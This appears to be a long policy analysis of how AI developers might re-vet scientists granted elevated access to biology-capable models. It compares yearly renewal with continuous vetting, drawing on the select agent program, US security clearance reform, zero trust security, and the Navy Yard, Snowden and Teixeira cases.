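If each check has a 95% chance of detecting a scientist's departure, yearly renewal detects it in under seven months on average. Nobody has measured the chance of detecting malicious intent, but if it were 5%, for illustration, yearly renewal would take an average of 19.5 years. Renewing every six months would cut this to just under ten years, which would still leave the scientist ample time to do harm.

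Even that is optimistic, because the checks aren't really independent. Someone who passes one check on the strength of a clean record and a loyal employer will probably pass every later one the same way, as a front institution would with its paperwork.

A check can also only help if it falls between the scientist turning malicious and misusing the model. If that gap is a month, a yearly check has a 1 in 12 chance of falling within it and then a 5% chance of working, so it stops about 1 such person in 240. Checking every six months stops about 1 in 120, but in a program with 10,000 users and a $50 check, it costs another $500,000 a year. If malicious scientists are as rare as they appear to be, the developer could almost certainly spend that money better.

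### Three-year approvals for dangerous pathogens

The best-documented example of scheduled renewal for biologists is the select agent system. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the institution's responsible official first submits the scientist's details, and the scientist then fills in a form and provides fingerprints. The FBI's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* puts the time to complete the form at 90 minutes.

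The FBI then searches electronic records for facts that disqualify somebody by law. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, these include:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- being a fugitive, or being in the United States illegally
- unlawful drug use
- a court finding of mental incapacity, or commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
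- membership of a terrorist organization.

The government can also refuse people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power. It looks for specific facts and does not assess character, so a resentful scientist with no record would pass.

The current rule, eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, limits an approval to three years. The limit was five years when NSABB reviewed the system in 2009. Institutions typically have to renew their own registration every three years as well.

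The Federal Select Agent Program's renewal process seems designed to avoid interrupting research. The program notifies the responsible official 180, 90, 60 and 45 days before an approval expires. The scientist submits a new form during the last 90 days and doesn't normally need to give fingerprints again. An approved scientist can also work at a second institution without another check. An AI developer could easily copy most of this, which would address the worry that scientists will lose access while waiting for a renewal to be processed.

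An approval can end before the three-year date, though. An institution that ends somebody's access must tell the government immediately and give the reason. The approval ends as soon as the program receives the notice, even if staff process it later. The government can also cancel an approval at any time if it learns something relevant to the original check.

At the end of 2024, the program had 8,902 approved people, who held 9,225 approvals because some worked at more than one institution. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals. If approvals ended only when their three years ran out, a stable program would have granted about a third of its total, or 3,075. The much higher actual number suggests that many approvals end early and are replaced by approvals for new people. If the program's size is steady and everyone who stays renews at three years, about 22% of approvals end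 each year. This estimate is rough, partly because one person can hold several approvals, but it supports λ = 0.2 as a sensible guess for working biologists.

In the same year, the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and a court or other authority had found one mentally incompetent. Four people appealed, and all four lost. From 2015 to 2023, the FBI identified between 10 and 30 barred people each year. The published figures combine first-time applicants with people renewing, so they don't show how many of the 18 had passed an earlier check and later become ineligible, which would be the most useful number for judging the value of renewal.

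None of the 18 was barred for belonging to a terrorist organization. The program also reports that since 2003 nobody in the general public has fallen ill or died because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This record is weak evidence on whether the interval is right, because insider attacks are so rare that two decades without one would be unsurprising under a five-year limit, or perhaps under no limit.

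A long renewal interval, such as three years, can be reasonable if lapses are also reported quickly. In the cost model, if λ is 0.2 and nobody reports departures, a three-year interval is cheapest only when a stale approval does yearly harm worth about 1.6 times the cost of a check. That is hard to believe for access to anthrax. If institutions immediately report 98% of lapses, renewal has to catch only the remaining 2%. The three-year interval is then cheapest when the yearly harm is about 56 times the cost of a check, which is much more plausible.

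AI developers should be careful about copying the three-year period, because an outdated approval is a bigger problem for AI access. The program tells institutions to retrieve keys, change locks or disable passwords when someone's access ends. A scientist who leaves a pathogen laboratory hands in a key card and can no longer reach the freezer, even if the paperwork is late, but a former employee's AI account might still work from home.

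### Extra assessment for the most dangerous agents

The government decided that a records check every three years was not enough for the worst pathogens. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the Agriculture Department agency that helps run the program, issued a rule titled *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012). The rule created a top tier, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage. Tier 1 includes anthrax and foot-and-mouth disease virus. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents.

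Institutions that hold biological select agents must assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives two examples of insiders that show why. One is a scientist who is coerced or manipulated into helping outsiders. The other misuses an agent after a significant event in their own life. Both could have been entirely trustworthy at the entry check, and either could act before the next one.

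The ongoing assessment must include ways for people to report their own problems and those of their colleagues, procedures for monitoring, and training in both. The guidance suggests monitoring methods such as yearly performance and health evaluations, periodic reviews of whether a person's duties still require access, and periodic checks of criminal records and visa status. Anyone found to be legally barred from access loses it immediately. Staff must also have a yearly briefing on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior.

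Most of those methods are also scheduled checks, but they are done locally and more often than the FBI's national check. Only the reporting is strictly continuous, since colleagues in the Tier 1 system can raise concerns at any time.

One person who commented on the draft wanted video monitoring, a rule that two people must always enter together, and psychological assessment. APHIS had already considered and rejected these as general requirements, to give institutions flexibility and avoid unduly impeding research, but institutions can still adopt them. The rules also don't specifically require monitoring of scientists' medical conditions or medication, although an institution may decide that its occupational health program should do this. The drawback is that two laboratories with the same pathogen could watch their staff very differently.

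The guidance also encourages institutions to let people temporarily "opt out" of Tier 1 access, for example during a long illness, without reporting it to the government. AI developers should consider offering a similar option. A scientist on parental leave doesn't need an open account with relaxed safeguards, and is more likely to suspend it if getting it back takes one email instead of a new application.

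### Shorter intervals for riskier users

Banks face a similar problem, because a customer who looked honest when opening an account may later use it to launder money. They commonly sort customers by risk and review the riskiest ones most often. A European Union regulation adopted in 2024, which applies from July 2027, will require banks to update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on everyone else at least every five years. US rules set no fixed interval, but regulators expect banks to update customer information according to risk, often because routine monitoring of transactions has turned up something new.

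Anthropic's intervals follow the same pattern, at a year for standard grants and six months for high-risk ones. The US government's old clearance reinvestigations did too, since they were more frequent for people with higher clearances. Reports of Anthropic's launch gave no detailed reason for the two periods. In the cost model, halving the interval makes sense if the lapse rate multiplied by the harm is four times as high. The high-risk grant seems to meet that condition easily, because it covers a single project, which may well end sooner than a team does, and the possible harm is greater.

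High-risk access might justify an interval much shorter than six months. If a stale high-risk approval were 100 times as harmful as a standard one, and a check cost the same, the developer should renew it ten times as often, or about every five weeks. But an expert review of a dangerous project costs more than a quick check of a standard form, and Anthropic's usage monitoring should lower the expected harm by catching some misuse between renewals. Six months could be about right once both are included, but that is a judgment rather than a result of the model.

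OpenAI relies on customers with trusted access to report changes, and its terms don't specify a renewal period. Judging by the model, this is good enough for most departures if customers report reliably. A yearly expiry date would be little burden for OpenAI and would protect it against customers who don't report reliably.

### Rubber stamps and patient attackers

Critics can say that scheduled renewal soon becomes a formality. Almost everyone passes, so reviewers stop reading the forms, and users learn to paste in last year's answers. There is a lot of truth in this. A reviewer who has approved 200 honest virologists in a row is unlikely to study the next application closely.

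However, even when renewal is a formality and no one reads the forms, the virologist who left her university loses her access when she doesn't renew. Renewal is most likely to fail when users answer the questions alone, because someone who has left can claim they haven't. Asking the institution instead solves most of this problem, provided that the person answering has some way of knowing whether the user has left.

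A developer can also test whether its renewals have become a formality. If λ is 0.2 and employers report nothing, about 18% of approvals should fail to renew after a year. If only 1% fail, either employers are reporting departures promptly or people who have left are getting renewed. The developer can find out which by calling the employers of 50 randomly chosen, recently renewed users and asking whether the users still work there.

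The other complaint is that an attacker who knows the renewal date can behave well until it passes, then have a year before the next check. This hardly matters for ordinary changes, since waiting doesn't make an expired contract valid again. The complaint is correct for hidden malice, but the fixed date is only a small part of the problem, because a check with a 5% chance of detecting anything gives an attacker little reason to plan around it.

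Checking people at random times would remove the safe period but catch departures less efficiently. If random checks came once a year on average, some people would go two or three years without one, and the program with 10,000 users would have about 1,670 stale approvals instead of 940. A better plan is to keep the fixed date and add a few random checks for the riskiest projects, with different questions from those on the renewal form.

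## The case for continuous evaluation: US security clearance reform

For decades the US government rechecked people with security clearances on fixed dates, much as it still rechecks scientists who work with dangerous pathogens. It has now almost entirely replaced those scheduled clearance checks with computer searches for new information about clearance holders, and people look into whatever turns up.

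A lot can happen to someone in five or ten years, and some of it, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, leaves a record almost immediately. If a computer can search those records cheaply, it makes little sense to wait years for a person to check them. Whether this works for scientists using AI models depends on which records an AI developer can search, and on how much of the government's system relies on powers that no company has.

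### Periodic reinvestigation and its backlogs

A security clearance is a federal agency's finding that someone is eligible to see classified information. It rests on a background investigation, which investigators updated in periodic reinvestigations. According to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013), they had to do this every five years for a Top Secret clearance, every ten for Secret and every 15 for Confidential, the lowest level. About 1.67 million people at the department had access to Secret information and about 876,000 to Top Secret, so ten years was the usual interval.

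In the simple model of scheduled renewal, a change that happens at a random time goes unchecked for half the renewal interval on average, which is five years for a Secret clearance on a ten-year cycle. The actual delay may have been longer. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that a Defense Department trial of continuous evaluation identified risks among Secret holders an average of 6 years and 7 months sooner than the ten-year cycle would have.

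The intervals were long partly because investigations were expensive. An initial investigation for a Top Secret clearance cost $3,959 in fiscal year 2014. A Secret clearance investigation for service members and contractors cost only $210, but 20–25% of Secret investigations also needed a $550 interview to resolve an issue. Despite the expense, many investigations were inadequate or incomplete; the department put the share at 31% in 2013.

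Investigators also fell behind. The government wanted agencies to finish the fastest 90% of reinvestigations within 195 days. GAO found that 84% of the agencies it examined met this goal in at least three of the four quarters of fiscal year 2012, but only 22% did so in 2016. By June 2017 the main investigating bureau had a backlog of about 673,000 cases, of which about 183,000 were reinvestigations. The bureau blamed the backlog partly on the loss of a large fieldwork contract in 2014 and on difficulty hiring investigators.

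People generally kept their access while they waited, so a ten-year check could easily become an eleven-year one. An AI developer could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If its renewal process is too thorough for reviewers to keep up with, it has to either cut off honest scientists or extend approvals without checking them.

### Snowden and the Navy Yard shooting

Two cases in 2013 made the gaps between checks a political problem. In June, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about surveillance. On September 16, Aaron Alexis, who worked for a Navy contractor and held a Secret clearance, used his valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard and killed 12 people.

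Alexis is the better example for supporters of continuous evaluation. The government had investigated him in 2007, and an investigation for a Secret clearance was valid for ten years, so no new one was due until about 2017. The Navy did not record several incidents, including arrests, in the system security officials used. A Navy official explained to the Department of Defense reviewers, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt." Later, his civilian employer noticed behavior that suggested psychological instability but didn't report it.

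The reviewers thought the events in Alexis's history gave little warning individually but formed a disturbing pattern together. They recommended a continuous evaluation program that would provide real-time information on everyone in the department with a clearance.

However, they also concluded that the clearance process was neither equipped nor designed to prevent this kind of violence. Automated checks might have found the arrests, but not the information his employer did not share. Alexis bought the shotgun two days before the attack, and a clearance review probably could not have moved that fast. Some of the failures were unrelated to timing. The original investigation lacked critical information, and the Navy attached conditions to his clearance but had no way to check that he met them.

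Snowden's case gives even less support to more frequent checks. Investigators had rechecked him in 2011, only two years before the leak. He leaked because he opposed the surveillance programs, and that opposition wouldn't show up in an arrest record or a credit report. The worry about insiders was reasonable, but better record searches would probably have helped with only part of one case.

### From Executive Order 13467 to Trusted Workforce 2.0

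The idea was older than either case. Defense researchers had been studying automated record checks since 2001. In June 2008, President George W. Bush first defined continuous evaluation in law, in the White House's *Executive Order 13467* (2008), as reviewing a person's background at any time during their eligibility, using government databases, commercial databases and other information lawfully available to security officials. Under the order, everyone eligible for classified information was subject to these reviews, and the Director of National Intelligence would decide how often they happened.

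Checks that can happen "at any time" are not necessarily continuous. A reform team's plan from the same year would have replaced reinvestigations with electronic checks every year for some people and at least every five years for others. This would have made periodic checks more frequent. The team hoped to have the system running by late 2010, but the government missed that date.

After the Navy Yard shooting, a White House review called for agencies to adopt continuous evaluation faster, and the government set new deadlines for 2014 and 2016, which it also missed. The Defense Department went ahead by itself, enrolling about 100,000 people at first, in October 2014, and reaching 500,000 by December 2016.

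President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13764* (2017) redefined continuous evaluation as a set of automated record checks, with rules for handling the results, for people with clearances or sensitive positions. It also added the broader term "continuous vetting" for reviewing anyone who works for the executive branch, including employees and contractors without access to classified information.

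The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned the presidential requirement into detailed policy with Security Executive Agent Directive 6. The Department of Commerce's *Continuous Evaluation* dates the directive to January 12, 2018, and describes the new checks as a supplement to the established procedures, not a replacement for them.

Agencies had been arguing about whether continuous evaluation should replace periodic reinvestigations. Defense Department officials told GAO they couldn't afford to do both. They expected a separate requirement to reinvestigate some people more often to cost $1.8 billion over five years. State Department officials agreed that dropping reinvestigations would save money, but worried about missing state and local police records that weren't yet automated. At the time, ODNI did not plan to drop reinvestigations.

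The Defense Department's view prevailed. In July 2018, the department began to defer reinvestigations by enrolling people in continuous evaluation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding* (2020), a document by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) on its backlog measures. A 2019 White House order made DCSA the government's main background investigator.

Also in 2018, the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of the whole vetting process in which continuous vetting would replace periodic reinvestigation. According to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a 1995 presidential order still requires periodic reinvestigation, but in February 2020 ODNI and the government's personnel office decided that people enrolled in a good enough continuous vetting program would count as complying with it.

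The government adopted continuous evaluation partly to find problems sooner, but also because it had a huge backlog and needed something cheaper. An AI developer with a few thousand approved scientists doesn't have that second reason, so the reform is weaker evidence than it first appears that scheduled checks are bad for security.

### How continuous vetting works

Enrollment begins with a long questionnaire about the person's life and signed releases that let the government collect records. According to DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), a contractor with no questionnaire date on file must complete one before enrolling. People consent by signing, but anyone who refuses can expect to lose the clearance and perhaps the job that depends on it.

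Computers then search records about the person. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, these include criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. The Department of Homeland Security also set up a project to supply foreign travel records. The version of the system now used for clearance holders checks seven sources. It also receives incident reports and information from insider threat programs, which look for employees who might misuse their access.

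The word "continuous" is a slight exaggeration. When GAO examined the Defense Department's system in 2017, the system ran searches daily, monthly, quarterly or annually, depending on the source. A debt that appeared just after an annual search could therefore go undetected for almost a year.

Agencies can learn of arrests sooner if the FBI notifies them without waiting for a search. In its Rap Back service, the FBI keeps a person's fingerprints on file and tells the subscribing agency if police later submit matching prints. Matching by fingerprint avoids most confusion between people with similar names. The service misses arrests for which police never send the prints, and serious conduct that doesn't lead to an arrest. The government planned to begin enrolling contractors in the service in March 2026.

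A search result that looks worrying produces an alert, which only prompts a review. In the Defense Department's process, an analyst asks whether the alert concerns the right person, whether the issue is new to officials, and whether it is relevant to a clearance decision. A supervisor checks the analyst's answers. If all three answers are yes, the analyst sends a report to the person's security manager.

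Investigators then gather more facts if they need them. For instance, a database may show an arrest for assault but not that prosecutors dropped the case because the police had the wrong man. Someone has to find this out before an official, called an adjudicator, can sensibly decide whether the person keeps the clearance.

The adjudicator applies 13 guidelines, which the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) lists as:

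- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behavior, personal conduct and outside activities
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption, and drug involvement
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information, and use of information technology.

Negative information under one guideline doesn't automatically end a clearance. Adjudicators have to consider how recent the behavior is, whether it forms a pattern, and whether anything makes it less worrying. For example, a contact in a foreign government might raise a concern about foreign influence, but a much smaller one if the person met that contact on official US business.

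Automated searches are well suited to the guidelines on criminal conduct and finances, and can pick up some drug and alcohol problems through arrests. They can reveal very little about allegiance or psychological conditions, since useful information about these usually comes from the person or the people around them.

If the adjudicator revokes the clearance, the holder can appeal, usually to an agency board or an administrative judge. Courts generally won't review the decision itself. Defense officials told GAO that people had the same procedural protections after an automated alert as in a periodic reinvestigation.

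The government also automates some decisions, mainly the easy ones. *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026) reported that 34 agencies used automated adjudication for 102,100 favorable decisions in fiscal year 2025. AI developers could likewise let software renew straightforward approvals and leave any decision to withdraw access to a person.

### The duty to self-report

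Clearance holders must also report certain changes in their lives, including foreign travel. These duties come from a directive called SEAD 3, and ODNI's *SEAD 3 Toolkit* provides materials on it for agencies. The duties apply to everyone with classified access or a sensitive position, according to Berkeley Lab's *Clearance Reporting*. People must report even if the government could find the same information itself.

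Self-reporting is useful because clearance holders usually know about their own problems first, but it is unreliable because those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to say nothing. ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014) describes an Army pilot program in which 21.7% of 3,370 people had unfavorable information that nobody had reported.

Automated checks should make clearance holders more honest, because if they expect the government to find out about an arrest anyway, hiding it brings little benefit and makes the arrest look worse. Defense officials told GAO they believed enrollment would have this effect, but they did not present it as a measured result.

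AI developers can use a milder version of the same incentive. OpenAI already requires customers with trusted access to report material changes to their applications. A customer will take that duty more seriously if OpenAI sometimes compares its list of users with a university's staff directory. Developers should also make honest reporting safe, since a scientist who expects to lose access for reporting a new project will be tempted to describe it as the old one.

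### Where the reform stood in 2026

The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by October 1, 2021 (Reff, 2021, *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*). This first version used only some of the planned automated checks. At the time, officials hoped to have the full system in place by October 2023.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) put enrollment in continuous vetting at 78% of the whole federal workforce for the quarter ending in June 2026, and at 54% among people in positions of public trust that don't involve national security. The council, which oversees the reform, now expects full enrollment in September 2028. It rated progress on managing risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

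Retiring the old system went better. On May 19, 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that it would no longer require periodic reinvestigations of contractors with clearances. At the end of June it withdrew all but a few of its reinvestigation products, though it will finish the reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered. According to the Performance Accountability Council, agencies scheduled 73 reinvestigations in the quarter ending that month, compared with 7,716 in the second quarter of the previous fiscal year. Jones notes that the government has kept some reinvestigations to resolve serious issues that continuous vetting finds.

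Continuous vetting also creates work for investigators. Agencies warned about this in 2017, and DCSA's open investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the spring of 2026. The council attributed the increase to higher demand, including follow-up on continuous vetting alerts.

The scheduled step survives in another form: contractors with clearances must still submit an updated questionnaire and new signed releases every five years, whatever their level. For most of them, this is more frequent than before, because Secret clearance holders used to go through the process every ten years.

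| Clearance level | Old interval between reinvestigations | Interval between questionnaires for contractors since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 5 years | 5 years |
| Secret | 10 years | 5 years |
| Confidential | 15 years | 5 years |

DCSA defends the extra paperwork by saying that current information makes the automated checks work better and helps investigators find people faster. This seems right. A computer can't search properly for somebody who has changed her name if nobody has entered the new one. People can also report facts that may not be in any database, such as a new relationship with a foreign official.

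The best-known example of continuous evaluation still relies on a schedule. The government dropped the expensive scheduled investigation and kept a cheaper scheduled form. This suggests that a developer that adds automated checks for AI access should probably keep its annual renewal.

### Zero trust in computer security

Computer security specialists reached a similar position. Companies traditionally put a strong barrier around their networks and trusted anyone inside it, so an attacker who stole one password could move around as freely as an employee.

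The alternative is called zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, sets out a widely used version. The system grants access separately for each session and doesn't trust users just because they are on the company's network. Before allowing a connection, it checks who is asking, what they want to reach and whether their device is secure. It can also monitor behavior. If a virologist's account normally sends 20 questions a day from Boston and suddenly sends 2,000 from another country, the system could demand a new login or stop the session.

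A one-time credential check looks a lot like the old barrier, because the developer then trusts whoever holds the account. Under the zero trust argument, the developer should treat the original approval as one piece of evidence and reassess at each session whether access still makes sense.

The argument is convincing for stolen accounts and former employees. A developer can check a hardware key or a university login in a fraction of a second, and the right answer is usually clear. The argument is much less convincing for malicious insiders, because a scientist who has decided to cause harm will still have the correct key, a secure laptop and a real job, and will pass these checks every time.

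Applying zero trust to the content of each question would also bring back the refusals that elevated access is meant to reduce. A developer can avoid this by checking the account, device and affiliation at every session without vetting most of the questions.

### Why cheap checks favor continuous evaluation

The cost model for scheduled renewal helps explain when continuous evaluation is worthwhile. The best renewal interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a check, so scheduled renewal approaches continuous evaluation as checks become almost free. The example program did best by renewing every year when a check cost $50. It should renew about every five weeks if a check costs 50 cents, and about every four days if it costs half a cent.

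Some automated checks cost more. In 2017 the government's investigation bureau offered other agencies a set of continuous evaluation checks for $45 a person. At that price, the same model gives a best interval of about 11 months, which is close to annual renewal. Confirming that a university login still works costs far less, so a developer has good reason to do it continuously.

The model leaves out the cost of having people review alerts. Searching twice as often doesn't double this cost, because one arrest should lead to one review whether the system finds it in a day or a month. But the cost can still be large. Jones reports about 1.13 new alerts needing review per 100 enrolled people each quarter. At that rate, an AI program with 10,000 users would need about 452 reviews a year, which would cost about $226,000 at an illustrative $500 each.

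Cheap checks also miss changes that leave no record. A daily search of arrest records, for example, will find nothing on a scientist who has never been arrested.

### What an AI developer can copy

The premise that people change between checks also applies readily to elevated AI access. It is probably truer of working biologists than of clearance holders, since young scientists move so often. Other parts of the government's system are harder to copy, as the table shows.

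| Part of continuous vetting | What the government relies on | What an AI developer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | Signed releases as a condition of the clearance | Contract terms as a condition of access |
| Arrests | FBI fingerprint matching | Reports from the scientist or employer |
| Finances and travel | Financial databases and border records | Commercial background reports, within legal limits |
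| Investigation | Federal investigators | Questions to the scientist and the institution |
| Decision and appeal | Adjudicators, 13 guidelines and appeal boards | Its own reviewers, published rules and appeals |
| Updated questionnaire | A form that is a crime to falsify | A renewal form, with loss of access for lying |

The biggest gap is in criminal and security records. A private company can't simply subscribe to the FBI's arrest notices for its customers, and it has no access to terrorism databases. Clearance holders are also nearly all US citizens, whereas OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to organizations worldwide. Even if a developer could get US records, they would reveal little about a biologist in Brazil, so a developer that relied on them would monitor its American users much more closely than its other users.

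Clearance holders accept intrusive searches because their careers depend on keeping their clearance, but a scientist who objects to sharing bank records with an AI company can use an open-weight model or do the work without AI. The scientists who leave will mostly be honest people who value their privacy, so a very intrusive program could lose much of its benefit without removing many dangerous users.

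On the other hand, a developer can see what people do with their access, which the government's record searches don't reveal. A credit report might show that a clearance holder needs money, but that is at best an indirect sign of spying. A record of someone's questions to a model is much closer to the misuse the developer wants to prevent. The developer can also suspend an account in seconds, without having to recover documents or keys.

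Developers need no special powers to adopt the decision process. Any developer can require a person to confirm that an alert concerns the right user, is new and is relevant before it acts on the account. It can also publish its grounds for withdrawing access and have a second reviewer hear appeals. OpenAI's trusted access terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion, but the company could still promise to give reasons. These steps would take few resources and would protect the many users whose activity looks strange but has an innocent explanation.

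Developers could also rely on some of the government's checks. A scientist approved to work with select agents has passed an FBI check, and the scientist's institution must tell the government when that access ends. The developer could ask the institution to send it the same notice, so it would learn that the approval had ended without needing to know about the scientist's arrests, health or debts.

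## What continuous vetting has caught and missed

Continuous vetting finds arrests and debts years sooner than the old reinvestigations would have. It is much less clear whether it prevents leaks or attacks, the outcome that matters to an AI developer considering a similar system. The government publishes many figures on enrollment and processing times, but very little about what happens to people after an alert.

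### Enrollment, alerts and withdrawn clearances

In September 2026, a DCSA official said the system covered about 948,000 contractor employees, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, according to ExecutiveGov. That implies a total enrollment of about 3.8 million. In December 2024, DCSA's director put the number of clearance holders at roughly four million, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says*.

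The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* calls an alert actionable if officials had not already heard about the issue from the enrolled person or someone else. The rate Jones reports, 1.13 such alerts per 100 enrolled people, covers October to December 2025.

| Measure | Latest figure | Period | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
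| People enrolled | About 3.8 million (estimate) | September 2026 | Everyone in continuous vetting |
| New actionable alerts | 1.13 per 100 people | October–December 2025 | Enrolled people |
| Pending investigations of alerts | 27,000, up from 9,000 | April–June 2026 | DCSA's alert cases |
| Alerts confirmed on review | Not in the council's quarterly reports | – | – |
| Alerts leading to action | Not in the council's quarterly reports | – | – |
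| Clearances withdrawn after an alert | Not in the council's quarterly reports | – | – |

The best clue to the missing figures comes from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. Before the government can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, it must prepare a statement of reasons, which the office's lawyers review. The office's director told the government's advisory committee on contractor security, NISPPAC (2026), that its lawyers had reviewed 1,024 statements over the past calendar year.

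If contractors trigger alerts at the average rate, they account for about 43,000 new alerts a year. Even if every statement of reasons had come from an alert, fewer than 1 alert in 40 would have led the government to propose revoking a clearance. The true share is probably lower, because the statements also cover new applicants, but some people presumably resign before they receive one.

A low rate of withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that vetting has failed. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency sometimes works with the person to deal with a problem before it grows. A repayment plan may be a better response to a large debt than removing the person from their job.

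The lawyers rejected 90 of the 1,024 statements, almost 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. An AI developer should expect to make some mistakes too.

Alerts also take time to resolve. At the Department of Homeland Security, the average time to adjudicate one ranged from about 15 days to 71, depending on the part of the department. Longer delays reduce the benefit of finding an arrest within a day. Contractors complained at the September meeting that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs.

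### How much earlier the system finds problems

In October 2021, DCSA (2021) reported that continuous vetting was finding problems among contractors with Secret clearances 7 years and 1 month before their next reinvestigation was due to begin. For contractors with Top Secret clearances, the lead was 2 years and 7 months.

These figures depend heavily on the old reinvestigation schedule. A problem that arises at a random time would have waited half the interval between reinvestigations on average, so any system that found problems immediately would find them about two and a half years sooner for Top Secret holders, which is almost exactly what DCSA reported. For Secret holders it would find them five years sooner, so DCSA's higher figure needs another explanation. Perhaps many of those Secret holders had only recently received their clearances.

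The calculation also leaves out other ways officials might have learned of the problem. Contractors had to report arrests and serious debts anyway. According to ClearanceJobs' blog, DCSA had received 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractors at one point in fiscal year 2021, and about 8,000 had not reported the issue first. For the others, the alerts gave the government information it already had or was about to get, so the real gain was close to zero.

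Continuous vetting could have brought information about the 8,000 to light years sooner. Some were presumably hiding something, but in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* (2025), a former ODNI adviser said that people forgot to report things such as foreign travel and arrests. A reminder might therefore recover some of the same information for less money.

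These averages exclude the problems that continuous vetting missed. A system that found only one arrest in ten, each on the day it happened, would have the same average as one that found every arrest that quickly.

### Weak measurement and a late computer system

GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programs in 2018, partly because the process lacked performance measures. In a later review, GAO found that most of the ODNI data it examined were not reliable enough for overseeing the process, and that ODNI had not used data effectively in its oversight. Agencies had also miscalculated how long cases took. ODNI raised concerns about GAO's recommendations without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing with them.

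These findings cover the whole clearance process, so they don't show that continuous vetting fails, but they do mean that officials would have trouble proving it works. Congress has also removed one source of evidence. The fiscal year 2024 defense authorization act repealed a requirement that inspectors general assess the effectiveness and fairness of their agencies' enhanced personnel security programs, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems*.

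The Defense Department began work on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system that supports continuous vetting, in late 2016 and planned to have it fully running by 2019. It missed that date and several later ones. According to Defense One, GAO blamed the delays on unreliable schedules and cost estimates. By 2025 the project was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget and had delivered few new capabilities. At a 2024 Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, a senator called the rollout "literally" a disaster and warned that the whole reform would fail without the system.

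The department approved a new three-year plan in November 2024. According to Jones, the target for finishing development is fiscal year 2027, and the projected further cost is $2.2 billion. That is about $580 for each person now in continuous vetting, although NBIS also handles initial investigations. The council expects clearance holders to move to the full version of continuous vetting in fiscal year 2028 if NBIS is ready.

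An AI developer with a few thousand approved scientists can avoid most of this expense, since ordinary software can track them. It could still repeat the government's mistake of building the alerts first and checking only later whether they help. Recording the outcome of every alert from the first day would cost almost nothing.

### A warrant found in a day

The best public example of a timely alert comes from DCSA itself. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reported an account that William Lietzau, then the agency's director, gave in October 2021. About two months earlier, a check of criminal records had found a fugitive warrant for attempted murder and felonious assault, over an incident from the day before. DCSA worked with the police, who arrested the person five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due.

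This was a success. Without the alert, a fugitive might have kept a security clearance for another five years, and the arrest may have prevented more violence. But the police already had a warrant and were looking for this person, and the alert came too late to prevent the incident. Lietzau didn't name the person or describe any threat to classified information.

His other example was a January 2021 alert about someone under government investigation for ties to a terrorist organization. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports that the alert arrived three days after the person enrolled, when a reinvestigation might have been eight years away. Here too, another part of the government already had the information, and continuous vetting passed it to the people responsible for the clearance.

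Alerts that come so soon after enrollment may also make the system look more effective than it is, because the first search can find anything since the last investigation, while later searches find only what is new.

Continuous vetting can prevent a leak only if the person leaves a record beforehand, the search finds it, and someone acts on it in time. Suppose half of future leakers leave such a record, the search finds 90% of those records, and officials act in time on half of the records found. The system would then stop 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 22%, of leaks. A perfect search would raise this only to 25%. If the search still found 90% of records but officials acted in time on 90% of those, the figure would be about 40%.

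### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Warning signs appeared before he had a clearance. According to prosecutors' filings, his high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at school. The local police cited those remarks when they refused him a firearms card. In November 2020, by then in the Guard, he wrote to an officer arguing that he had matured, according to Electrospaces (2023).

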